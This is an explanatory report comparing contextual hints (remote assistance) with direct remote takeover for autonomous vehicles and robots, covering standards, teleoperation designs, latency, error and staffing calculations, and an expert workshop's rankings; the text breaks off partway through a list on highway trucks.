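# Human help for autonomous vehicles and robots: contextual hints compared with direct takeover

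## How a person can help a stuck robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, plans what to do and does it without a person directing each movement. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, and many robot arms work the same way. All such machines sometimes meet situations they cannot handle. A common solution is to connect the machine to a person, often many kilometres away, who helps it resolve the problem and then lets it continue on its own.

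A person can help in two basic ways. They can give a contextual hint, which is information or advice, such as an answer to a question or a suggested path, that the machine uses to make its own decision while keeping control. Or they can use direct takeover, commanding the machine's motion in real time in place of its own decisions. For road vehicles, giving hints from a distance is usually called remote assistance, and taking over from a distance is usually called remote driving. Several designs fall between these two.

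Most engineers use the term "edge case" for any rare or unusual situation that nobody built or trained the system to resolve by itself. The British Standards Institution defines it more formally as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", as quoted in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021). *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case in which an automated vehicle stops to give right of way to a car that is badly parked at the entry to a junction. A human driver would wait a little and then edge forward, but the automated vehicle stays where it is. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues judge that the task of programming a response to every such case in advance may never be complete.

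### Sensing, planning, acting

Splitting a machine's work into stages helps show where a person can step in. Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, use a standard pipeline of sensing, planning and acting. Sensing covers the cameras, lasers and other sensors, plus the perception software that turns their signals into a list of objects and a map of free space. Planning starts with behaviour (overtake or wait), then fixes a path, then a trajectory, which is the path plus a speed for each part of it. Acting means following that trajectory with the steering, motor and brakes. A robot arm picking up a cup goes through the same stages when it locates the cup, plans the reach and moves its joints.

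Most failures occur in the first two stages. Brecht and colleagues drew on an analysis of 2,629 disengagements, or times the automation switched off, that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles between December 2020 and November 2021. Object detection caused 708 of them and path planning 669. A remote person could in principle resolve these, as well as failures in localization, trajectory planning and lane detection, which together account for roughly four in five disengagements. A remote person can't fix a broken actuator or a general software failure. The reports seldom give enough detail to reconstruct the scene, so the stage that failed is better known than the situation in which it failed.

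*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International known in the industry as J3016, defines terms for dividing the work between person and vehicle. Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking and accelerating, detecting, classifying and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to travel. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can perform the whole task. The standard grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis that serve a fixed district, the ADS performs the whole task within set conditions, and no human needs to stand ready to intervene.

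A Level 4 system must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may leave the traffic lanes first or stop where it is. In principle, then, the remote person's job is to get the vehicle moving again, not to prevent a crash. However, a car stopped in its lane still blocks the street, so the stop is safe mainly for the people inside.

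### Six designs

The Munich researchers distinguish six designs, set out here from the most human involvement to the least.

| Design | What the person sends | What it replaces in the pipeline | Who executes the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | Sensing, planning and the control part of acting | The person, through the vehicle's actuators |
| Shared control | The same commands | Planning and control; the vehicle's perception keeps running as a check | The person, unless the vehicle overrides a command |
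| Trajectory guidance | A path with speeds | Sensing and all of planning | The vehicle, which follows the trajectory as given |
| Waypoint guidance | Points that form a path | Decision-making and path planning | The vehicle, on a trajectory it plans itself |
| Collaborative planning | A choice among paths that the vehicle proposes | Decision-making | The vehicle |
| Perception modification | A correction to the vehicle's model of its surroundings | Nothing; it edits the output of sensing | The vehicle |

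Direct control is the method closest to ordinary driving. The person sits at a steering wheel and pedals and watches video sent over a mobile network. A system from 1997 already had two weaknesses that researchers are still working on. The signal takes time to travel, and a person watching screens has a poorer sense of the surroundings than a driver in the vehicle.

In shared control, software on the vehicle checks each of the operator's commands against the objects and free space it detects, and overrides any command that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. This safeguard depends on the same perception that may have caused the vehicle to get stuck. If the vehicle has stopped for an object that does not exist, the software may also prevent the operator from driving through it. Brecht and colleagues conclude that the operator needs a way to overrule the vehicle's perception.

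In trajectory guidance, the operator sends a path and the vehicle steers itself along it, so network delay does not affect the steering. In one version that Majstorović and colleagues review, the operator sends the path in segments a few metres long, and the vehicle stops at the end of each segment unless the next has arrived. The operator no longer has to keep the vehicle steady but still does all the looking and planning.

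Waypoint guidance and collaborative planning both require the vehicle's perception to be working. In waypoint guidance, the person usually clicks points on a camera image or a map. Software joins them into a path, and the vehicle's own planner follows that path as far as the surroundings allow, so the route driven can differ from the route drawn. Progress is often slow, with frequent stops. In collaborative planning, which the 2022 survey calls interactive path planning, the vehicle's software generates many feasible paths, groups the similar ones and displays the best of each group over the camera image. The person only has to pick one, and the software smooths it, adjusts it to avoid obstacles and drives the vehicle along it.

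In perception modification, the operator corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings and leaves the planning to the vehicle. The operator sees the vehicle's object list and grid map in a 3D view overlaid with video, draws a polygon around the doubtful object and marks the area as free space or as an obstacle. Once a false obstacle is removed, the vehicle can plan its path as usual. The method helps only when the model contains an error, so it can't help a vehicle that perceives a busy junction correctly but finds no gap. How well each of the six designs works depends on the scene, and the eight experts whom Brecht and colleagues convened ranked different designs first for different situations.

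### Where assistance ends and driving begins

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the dynamic driving task. In remote assistance, a distant person provides "information or advice" when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to perform the complete task. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the task in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS on steering, braking and acceleration. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that a Level 4 vehicle stays at Level 4 when it receives assistance but drops to Level 1 or 2, the range of ordinary driver support, when a person drives it remotely. They also note that assistance does not have to happen in real time, which matters a good deal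 when the network is slow.

The Munich researchers count direct control, shared control and trajectory guidance as remote driving, and the other three designs as remote assistance. This division is easy to accept at the ends of the range but much less clear in the middle, where the person sends a path. The SAE standard places the selection of waypoints outside the dynamic driving task and the planning of manoeuvres inside it, and a path drawn around a row of cones could count as either. The standard's first example of remote assistance is a person who gives a vehicle a new pathway around roadworks.

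An early system by Kay and Thorpe, which Majstorović and colleagues class as trajectory guidance, shows how similar remote driving and remote assistance can be. The operator set waypoints with a speed for each, and the vehicle followed them strictly. In waypoint guidance, the operator also sets waypoints, but the vehicle replans around whatever it perceives. A remote driver and a remote assistant could therefore place the same points on the same image, and only the vehicle's software would differ.

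Object classification raises a similar problem because it is part of the driving task, which the ADS is supposed to perform in full. Yet in another SAE example, a remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises that a supposed obstacle is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that, on a strict reading, the assistant is allowed to classify the bag but not to give that classification to the ADS. They found no clear rule for systems that supply such information and grouped them with the Level 4 and 5 methods.

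Other bodies have not settled the matter. A proposal for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, part of United Nations work on vehicle rules, covers cases where the ADS needs support with tactical functions while it performs the entire driving task, even though SAE defines tactical functions as part of that task. The proposal describes the area as developing. In Britain, BSI (2023) widened its definition of remote driving to include safety-critical intervention from beyond line of sight. The previous version covered only performing the driving task. The label affects who legally counts as the driver. A simpler test for comparing how the designs behave is whether the vehicle can depart from what the person sent.

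### One construction zone, two ways

Suppose roadworks narrow a street from two lanes to one, but some cones have shifted and others have fallen over, so it is unclear which lane is closed. Miller (2026) discusses this case in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, and *Fleet response*, the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own remote assistance, describes a similar one. Both describe how such a system should behave rather than a specific logged event.

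The ADS requests a contextual hint when it has low confidence about which lane is passable. The vehicle slows, moves to the side of its lane if it can, and sends a person its sensor data and the question "Which lane do the cones close?" That person sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the vehicle perceives, and can rewind the video to see how the situation developed. The ADS keeps processing sensor data while it waits, since a van may pull away and resolve the uncertainty before anyone replies.

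The person answers that the right lane is closed and the left lane open. The vehicle then tests this hint in a refusal check before acting on it. In Miller's account, the ADS uses its own perception to check whether the left lane is clearly visible, whether anything stands in it, and whether the answer fits the sensor data. If the answer passes, the ADS plans a trajectory into the left lane and drives it. If it fails, the vehicle can request clarification or stay where it is. When an answer about lanes is not enough, a Waymo agent can request a particular lane or propose a path, which the software again evaluates before use. Normal operation resumes without a handover because the vehicle kept control throughout. Brecht and colleagues leave open whether the person should keep watching until the vehicle is clear of the cones.

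The refusal check is limited because it relies on the same perception that could not determine which lane was closed. The vehicle can detect a digger in the left lane, but if that lane is empty at the moment, it may well not detect that the road crew meant to close it. A wrong hint to use the left lane could then pass the check.

With direct takeover, the same vehicle stops in front of the cones, and an operator connects to it and drives it remotely. Miller attributes this kind of remote driving to the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide. The operator sees video streams and other sensor data, much as the remote assistant does, but must do more than work out which lane is open. As long as the vehicle is moving, the operator must also judge distances, watch for workers and oncoming traffic, and continuously send steering, throttle and brake commands.

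Under direct control, the vehicle carries out the operator's commands without checking whether the left lane was the right choice. A separate safety layer may still brake in an emergency or monitor the connection. Under shared control, the software blocks a command that would make the vehicle hit a cone it can perceive. If the connection fails partway through, the vehicle needs a way to stop safely without the operator, which is a research topic of its own. Once past the roadworks, the operator brings the vehicle to a point where the ADS can again perform the whole driving task, returns control and disconnects. Brecht and colleagues count the job as finished only when the vehicle no longer needs monitoring, so the job's duration includes the handover.

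Takeover has an advantage in this scene if a worker steps out and waves the vehicle across to the other lane. A remote driver can respond at once, but a remote assistant has already sent an answer and generally cannot change it while the vehicle acts on it.

### Supervisory and collaborative control

Both ways of helping are older than driverless cars. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how the space programme could operate a mechanical arm on the moon from Earth. The mechanical arms of the day worked over short distances, often through direct linkages, and an operator could control them in real time. But a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, and the operator waits as long again to see the result of any movement, in surroundings that nobody on the ground can observe directly. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a computer-controlled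 unit that could make limited decisions of its own under supervision from Earth. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to underwater vehicles and examined how the human's work changes with the degree of automation. Roboticists still use this scheme. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, places direct control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other.

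In supervisory control, the human is in charge and the machine carries out instructions. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that the robot should make requests of the human instead, and treat the human as "an imprecise, limited source of information". The question about the cones comes directly from this idea. To see how people would respond to it, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, had eight volunteers each spend about an hour driving a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory from a handheld computer. Sometimes the robot displayed a question, such as "Can I drive through?", with an image from its forward camera. The study shows how things go wrong but gives little evidence of how often, because it was qualitative and the researchers triggered some of the questions artificially. One volunteer could not tell from the image what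 the robot was supposed to drive through. When the robot stopped for a simulated rise in temperature and requested a new safety limit, two people set the limit as high as they could so that the question would not come back. Another got three questions in quick succession while steering through a narrow passage, said he was tired of answering, and ignored the robot until its safeguards would not let it move without a reply.

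## What calculation predicts about delay, error and staffing

Simple formulas for delay, error and staffing predict a good deal about hints and takeovers before anyone looks at field data. Companies publish few of the inputs these formulas need. Where no measured figure exists, an illustrative one can still show how the quantities depend on each other, but not how large they are.

### Delay

One-way latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote person. Video takes this long to reach a remote driver, and the driver's command takes as long to reach the vehicle. During these two trips, the vehicle covers a distance equal to its speed times twice the latency. The table uses median latencies from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) for the company's American and overseas assistance centres. Waymo's agents don't drive the vehicles, so the distances are those a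 remote driver would face on the same connections.

| Speed | 150 ms each way | 250 ms each way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 6.7 m |

These distances exclude the operator's reaction time and the steering's response time. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that the combined network and steering delay in a real remotely driven car could reach 750 ms, and describes the system as safe below 20 km/h. A car at 30 mph travels 10 metres in 750 ms.

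The larger problem is that steering is a continuous loop in which the driver sees the car drift, turns the wheel, sees the result and adjusts. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (Khalil and Kwon, 2026) separately models the delay in the video reaching the operator and the delay in the commands reaching the vehicle. Suppose the car is left of centre and the operator steers right. The car comes back to the centre, but the video still shows it on the left, so the operator keeps steering right and the car overshoots.

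A simplified model shows when the overshooting grows instead of dying out. In this model, the operator moves the car back towards the centre at *g* metres per second for every metre of error, but sees the error *T* seconds late. A standard result for this kind of delayed feedback is that the swings die out only if *g* × *T* is below π/2, or about 1.57. With an illustrative *g* of 4, a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds gives 1.2, so the car weaves and then settles. A delay of 0.5 seconds gives 2.0, so each swing is wider than the last. The operator can restore stability by correcting more gently, but the car then responds more slowly to a bend. Slowing down also helps, because the same turn of the wheel then moves the car sideways more slowly. *Global stability of vehicle-with-driver dynamics via Sum-of-Squares programming* (2025), which models a driver with a delay of 0.2 seconds, notes that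 there is usually a critical speed below which the car holds its path.

Khalil and Kwon found a similarly abrupt limit in simulation, using lane-keeping software to steer a car at 30 km/h from delayed video. The software completed every run at a one-way video delay of 150 ms but fewer than half at 225 ms, although the car travels only about 60 cm in the extra 75 ms. Delaying the commands as well made the results worse. The threshold may be different for people, who react more slowly than software but can anticipate a bend and slow down for it.

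A contextual hint stays outside this loop because the vehicle keeps steering from its own current sensor data, and the person's answer only concerns a place or a fact. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) sets out the same principle for convoys in which each vehicle sends path information to the one behind. The follower needs that information only when it reaches the place described, so a delay does no harm if it is shorter than the distance to that place divided by the follower's speed. A vehicle 40 metres from a row of cones reaches them in about 9 seconds at 10 mph and 3 seconds at 30 mph. Half a second of network delay is easily short enough at both speeds, but if an operator takes 30 seconds to answer, the vehicle has to slow down or stop. Once it has stopped, further delay only makes the trip longer, at least as long as the scene stays the same.

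A hint may be wrong if the scene changes before the vehicle acts. Suppose, for illustration, that relevant changes happen at random, once every five minutes on average. A hint based on a 30-second-old view then has roughly a one in ten chance of being out of date. Half a second of network delay accounts for less than 0.2 percentage points of that. A company that wants fresher hints should therefore get its operators to answer faster before it pays for a faster network.

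Neither design helps much in a sudden emergency. Hampshire, Bao and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Beyond safety drivers* that a remote driver can't step in when a collision is seconds away, because they must first understand the scene. They propose collecting hints in advance. The vehicle's software would predict trouble 10 to 30 seconds ahead, and the support centre would simulate several ways the scene could develop. Several people would each say what the vehicle should do in one of these versions, and the vehicle would use the answer for whichever version matched what happened. The underlying technique has worked on simple laboratory tasks. On the road it would need a lot of staff, since a single vehicle predicting trouble would occupy many people at once.

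### Error

The rate of unsafe acts under each design is a short product:

- Hints: unsafe acts per mile = *r* × *w* × *m*
- Takeover: unsafe acts per mile = *t* × *e*

For hints, *r* is the number of requests per mile, *w* is the chance that a hint is wrong and unsafe to follow, and *m* is the chance that the vehicle's refusal check misses the mistake. For takeover, *t* is the number of takeovers per mile and *e* is the chance that a takeover includes an unsafe handover or driving error.

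As an illustration, suppose a vehicle requests help once every 100 miles, one hint in 100 is wrong, and a check misses one in ten of the wrong hints. Hints would then lead to one unsafe act per 100,000 miles. If the takeover design needs help equally often and one takeover in 200 goes wrong, it would lead to one unsafe act per 20,000 miles, five times the rate with hints. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would have 40 unsafe acts a week with hints and 200 with takeover.

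This result is easy to reverse. Without the refusal check (*m* = 1), hints lead to one unsafe act per 10,000 miles, twice the rate with takeover. The advantage also disappears if the vehicle asks five questions for each takeover avoided, which is plausible because questions are easy to ask and one blocked street may need several.

A remote driver can make a mistake at the handover or anywhere along the way, so *e* also grows with the distance driven. With illustrative chances of one in 1,000 at the handover and one in 100,000 per metre, 400 metres of remote driving gives the one-in-200 figure. Driving 50 metres around a parked van gives about one in 670, which is not far from the one in 1,000 for a checked hint. Shared control lowers the takeover figure further, because the software blocks some of the operator's bad commands. The hint formula leaves out mistakes the ADS makes by itself while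 driving through a scene it has already found difficult.

The most uncertain term is *m*, because it depends on what the question is about. If the vehicle at the shifted cones estimates that the two lanes are equally likely to be closed, its sensor data fit right and wrong answers equally well. A check that uses only those data and rejects half the wrong answers will also reject half the right ones, often leaving the vehicle stuck. So *m* should be low for hints that conflict with a visible obstacle, and close to 1 for hints based on a misreading of what something means.

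Requests for help will mostly concern meaning, since the vehicle asks about what it can't judge. Suppose four wrong hints in five concern meaning, and the check misses 90% of those but only 5% of the rest. It then misses 73% of wrong hints overall, and hints lead to one unsafe act per 13,700 miles, which is worse than takeover. A company that tested its check only with hints to drive into obstacles would measure a 5% miss rate and conclude that the check was excellent.

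*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that all seven American companies it covers said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The road beside a stopped bus can be clear, so checking only for obstacles would not catch such a mistake. One case can't establish a rate, but this reasoning predicts failures of this kind.

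### Staffing

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) calculates it by dividing a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Activity time is how long the robot keeps making progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it. The driver of an ordinary car steers almost the whole time it is moving, so the two times are nearly equal and the fan-out is about one. Direct takeover also has a fan-out of about one while it lasts. A vehicle that drives for an hour and then needs a 30-second hint has a fan-out of 120. If the help takes five minutes, the fan-out is 12.

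Interaction time includes noticing which robot needs help, working out what it was doing, solving its problem and turning the solution into a command. To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to search mazes with 18 simulated robots each. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle. They kept 5.1 moving when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles, and 9.1 when those robots were in mazes with fewer obstacles. The equation is only approximate, because noticing a problem and working out what a robot was doing seem to take longer as the number of robots grows. People also redirected robots early when they didn't trust them, so distrust lowers a capable robot's fan-out below what its abilities would allow.

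When remote drivers handle whole trips, one person can serve more than one vehicle only because vehicles stand idle between trips. In a simulation of remotely driven freight, *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found almost no queueing with 0.6 operators per vehicle, and steeply rising losses below that. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, show that a busy ride-hailing fleet can serve customers better with fewer remote drivers than vehicles, because an idle vehicle is then more likely to be close to the next customer, which shortens the pickup. Both arrangements support far fewer vehicles per operator than the 120 that occasional short hints would allow.

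The average number of busy operators is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average length of a request in hours. If 3,000 vehicles each request help once an hour, hints that take 30 seconds keep an average of 25 operators busy, and takeovers that last five minutes keep 250 busy. These figures are illustrative, and answering a difficult question can take longer than a short drive.

A centre with exactly 25 operators would fall behind, because requests bunch up by chance. Call centres plan for this with the Erlang C formula, which gives the share of callers who have to wait when calls arrive independently and vary randomly in length. With 30 operators, a quarter of the 30-second requests have to wait, and those wait six seconds on average. Reducing that share to below 1% takes 39 operators. The takeover centre needs about 290 to reach the same standard, which is proportionally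 less spare staff, because random peaks and lulls cancel out better in a larger system.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, applied the formula to all driving in the United States, with 25.3 million vehicles on the road in the busiest hour. If vehicles made one request per 397 hours of driving, the country would need about 4,100 operators at one minute per request, 19,100 at five minutes and 37,500 at ten. If they made one five-minute request per hour of driving, it would need 7.2 million operators, more than the 4.4 million people who drive for a living there.

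Goodall also treats the lack of a free operator as a safety failure. The rate of such failures is the request rate multiplied by the chance that nobody is free, and he requires it to be no higher than the rate at which airline pilots become incapacitated in flight. In a system this large, tightening the target from one failure in 100 hours to one in a billion added only 6.3% to the staff. If a takeover has to start at once, this failure rate belongs in the error formula as an extra term. If the vehicle can stop safely and wait, the lack of a free operator causes a delay and perhaps a blocked street.

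### Requests that arrive together

Standard queueing formulas assume that vehicles request help independently. Hampshire and colleagues give a fallen tree as an example of when they don't, because it stops one vehicle and then those behind it. They estimated staffing for a future in which a tenth of American driving is driverless, vehicles request help every 11,000 miles and each request takes ten minutes. New York would need 103 operators at the busiest time if requests were independent, 111 if bursty and 122 if highly bursty. This method treats clustering as extra variation around the same average, so it suits many small incidents better than one big one.

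Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, a more mathematical paper with the same main title, analyse requests that arrive in batches. Their batches come from the scheme in which one vehicle sends many simulated scenes to many people, but the mathematics also applies when many vehicles ask for help at once. They found that staffing grows more slowly than the number of incidents, because unrelated incidents average out across a city. Los Angeles, for example, has more than twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. Requests with a single cause do not average out in this way, so staffing grows in exact proportion to the number that arrive together.

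A power cut that darkens the traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco, could make all 3,000 vehicles request help ten times as often. The hint centre's load would then rise from 25 busy operators to 250, the same as the takeover centre's ordinary load. The takeover centre's load would rise to 2,500, or nearly one operator per vehicle.

Few companies would keep 250 people on duty for an ordinary load of 25. With 39 operators, the hint centre can answer 78 requests a minute. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the queue grows until the vehicles still driving send only 78 a minute. At that point, about 470 vehicles are driving and nearly 2,500 are waiting, each for about half an hour. At a takeover centre with 290 operators, about 2,400 vehicles wait for about 40 minutes each. Short requests greatly reduce the staff needed on ordinary days, but they give almost no protection in a surge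 if the company cuts staff by the full amount this allows. They still make recovery easier, because the hint centre needs about 200 extra people to catch up, while the takeover centre needs more than 2,000.

More traffic alone adds much less delay. Goodall added a million vehicles to the night shift's busiest hour and kept the low rate of help requests per vehicle unchanged. More than half of the requests then had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. His later *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an event in which every vehicle in a city needs a remote driver at once. Boston alone would have about 147,000 such vehicles, nearly eight times the 19,072 operators who could support the whole country in normal conditions.

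The timing of requests can also depend on how busy the helpers are. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots that need hospital workers to load and unload them. Under a dispatch rule that tried to minimise late deliveries, 46% of robot missions started when no transport worker was idle, compared with 18% when the dispatcher chose missions at random. Sending a robot only when a worker was free halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used the robots less. A robotaxi company could similarly send fewer vehicles into a district where many are already waiting.

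*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) explains that when a centre can't answer everyone at once, the best order is to start with the machine for which delay does the most harm, provided that every answer takes the same time and the waiting machines can do nothing useful. The paper also models agents that find the missing information themselves after asking, as a waiting vehicle sometimes can. According to *Introducing ROADS* (2025), the number of vehicles that one person can handle at once depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. People have to decide how many missed requests to accept, because a formula can't determine that.

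### The missing inputs

The most important unknown is how often vehicles request help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. Goodall used the disengagements that companies report to California as a substitute. He notes that test drivers start some of these themselves and that vehicles may fail to detect some situations where they need a person. His figure of one request per 397 hours is about 400 times lower than the illustrative rate of one per hour, and the staffing estimates differ by almost as much.

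Durations are nearly as uncertain. Daw and colleagues assumed one minute per request, while Hampshire and colleagues, a team that includes the same three people, assumed ten. Waymo says about 70 agents are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, so if every vehicle were driving and every agent constantly busy, each vehicle could receive at most 84 seconds of help per hour. That limit is consistent with either nearly three 30-second hints an hour or one five-minute task every three and a half hours.

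*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot arms, measured 21 to 45 seconds of human intervention in runs that lasted 17 to 41 minutes, depending on the task. From these times, it calculates that ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 31% of the time. It also notes that these averages set no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait.

The formulas also treat their inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. An operator with a long queue may answer faster and less carefully, so *w* could rise during the same surges that make vehicles wait. Programming vehicles to request help at the slightest doubt will raise *r*, but many of the extra requests will be easy, so *w* may fall.

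Measuring the error terms would take a modest amount of data. If 3,000 independent requests pass without an unsafe act, a company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe acts is below one in 1,000 requests. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each making one request per hour, would produce that many in an hour, although a fair sample would have to cover different places, times and conditions. The slow part would be reviewing each request to decide whether the hint was wrong and, if so, whether the vehicle rejected it.

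## What experts and interviewed operators judge

The formulas treat all hints alike and all takeovers alike, but a method that removes a false obstacle in seconds may be useless at a busy junction. Error rates for each kind of situation have not been published, so researchers have asked experts and operators. Experts and operators can often tell that a design cannot solve a problem, because that follows from how the design works. Their estimates of how long a task takes, or how often an operator will make a mistake, are much weaker evidence, especially for designs that few of them have used.

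### The Munich workshop

Brecht and colleagues held a workshop because published experiments had not compared most of the six designs. They found four studies that compared direct control with shared control, one that compared direct control with trajectory guidance, and one that compared direct control with perception modification. None compared two kinds of hint. The eight experts at the workshop were four researchers in teleoperated or automated driving, a software engineer in autonomous driving, and three people from companies that offer teleoperation.

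For each of five scenes, the experts watched a simulated vehicle get stuck and then drive the intended way out. They spent 20 minutes rating the designs on five criteria and ten minutes discussing the scene. Averaged over the scenes, the ratings gave these ranks, where 1 is best:

| Criterion | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Collaborative planning | Perception modification |
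|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Risk from operator error | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness to a poor network | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Controllability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mental demand | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A hint design ranked first on four of the five criteria, and direct control ranked last on the same four. The experts expected hints to cope better with a poor network because each is a single message, and to be quick because the operator could disconnect straight after sending one. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats sustained monitoring as a mandatory part of remote driving. If a company also requires operators who send hints to watch until the vehicle is clear of the problem, much of the time saving disappears.

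The experts judged direct control best for controllability, or how well the operator can assess how critical a situation is and then choose and carry out a response. They attributed this to the familiar steering wheel and pedals and the operator's direct influence on the vehicle.

The ranking for operator error covers a narrow range of mistakes. The researchers devised this criterion because ordinary safety measures, such as the number of collisions, can't distinguish between designs that all end with the vehicle on the same path. Their examples of an error are selecting the wrong item on the screen and entering something inaccurately. An operator who misunderstands which lane the cones close will choose the wrong path without making either mistake. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to misunderstandings of this kind, which are the errors a refusal check is most likely to miss.

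The experts also ranked the designs for each scene, with some ties:

| Scene | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Collaborative planning | Perception modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacle | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocked lane beside a solid line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
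| Busy left turn | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Perception modification ranked first in three scenes and last in the other two. It ranked first in the false-obstacle scene, where bad weather makes the vehicle detect an obstacle that isn't there and stop in a one-way street. The only fault is one wrong entry in the vehicle's model of the street, so deleting it solves the problem. Shared control ranked last in this scene because its collision protection could also react to the false obstacle.

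In the left-turn scene, the vehicle waits at a T-junction and fails to use a gap in the busy oncoming traffic. Its perception is correct, so the operator has nothing obvious to edit, and half the experts said perception modification could not solve the scene. The experts put shared control first and direct control second. A remote driver can pick a gap, begin the turn and brake again if an oncoming car speeds up.

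In a separate overall vote, the experts put shared control first because it works in the widest range of situations. Collaborative planning and perception modification tied for second, and trajectory guidance came last. By a simple average of the scene ranks, collaborative planning would have come first, with 2.4 against 2.8 for shared control.

Both results depend on which scenes were chosen. The researchers selected them using California reports, in which object detection and path planning failed far more often than trajectory planning (254 cases) or lane detection (157). If each scene is weighted by the number of reported failures of its type, with the trajectory planning cases split between its two scenes, perception modification has an average rank of 1.8 and collaborative planning 1.9, while shared control drops to fourth at 3.9. This is only a rough check, because one scene can't represent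 a whole class of failures. It suggests that hints suit the most common failures and that shared control is valuable mainly for the rest.

Brecht and colleagues recommend building shared control and two hint designs, collaborative planning and perception modification. The operator would use shared control if neither hint design offers a solution, if the problem keeps changing, if the vehicle has to negotiate with other road users, or if a hint would require several decisions in a row, as it might over a long distance or with a poor view.

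The researchers leave out waypoint guidance because it covers similar situations to collaborative planning and ranked below it on every criterion except controllability. But waypoint guidance ranked above collaborative planning at the roadworks and the left turn, the two scenes where hints did worst. Trajectory guidance did badly partly because the experts assumed it had no collision avoidance, so a version with that protection might have ranked higher.

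The researchers acknowledge that eight people and five scenes are a small sample, and that the group included no fleet managers. Nobody used a working system, and the organisers explained the designs schematically, so each expert may have imagined a different version. The videos showed the vehicle taking the right path, so the experts compared ways of carrying out a known solution, not how likely an operator would be to find it. The ratings assume a vehicle with separate perception and planning software, which end-to-end networks lack. The Munich institute had itself worked on perception modification and collaborative planning, two of the three designs it recommends.

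### An argument about highway trucks

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) gives remote driving a larger role. Hans works for Vay, a Berlin company that sells remote driving. Their example is a Level 4 truck that carries goods between depots, mostly on highways, with a short stretch of ordinary streets at each end. They describe its surroundings using the six layers of PEGASUS, a method for analysing driving scenarios, and consider which kind of help would suit the truck in each layer.

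1. **Road.** Highways usually have adequate lane markings, but the streets near the depots may not. A remote driver can cover any distance without markings, while an assistant can only resolve a local problem.
2. **Traffic infrastructure.** A remote driver can help with difficult traffic lights and signs, and could take over on the move before a junction that regularly causes trouble. Weigh stations and toll stations follow a set procedure, so an assistant who can interpret the staff's instructions is generally enough.
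3. **Temporary changes.** Roadworks and crashes produce too many variations to predict. Hans and Walter strongly favour remote driving here and describe assistance as a last resort.
4. **Moving objects.** There is usually no time to hand over control, so the truck has to manage by itself. One exception is a lane change that it has tried and failed to make, which a remote driver could complete.
5. **Weather and visibility.** People are better than software at interpreting hidden lane markings or a snow-covered traffic light, which favours remote driving. Assistance is better for planning a new route around forecast bad weather.
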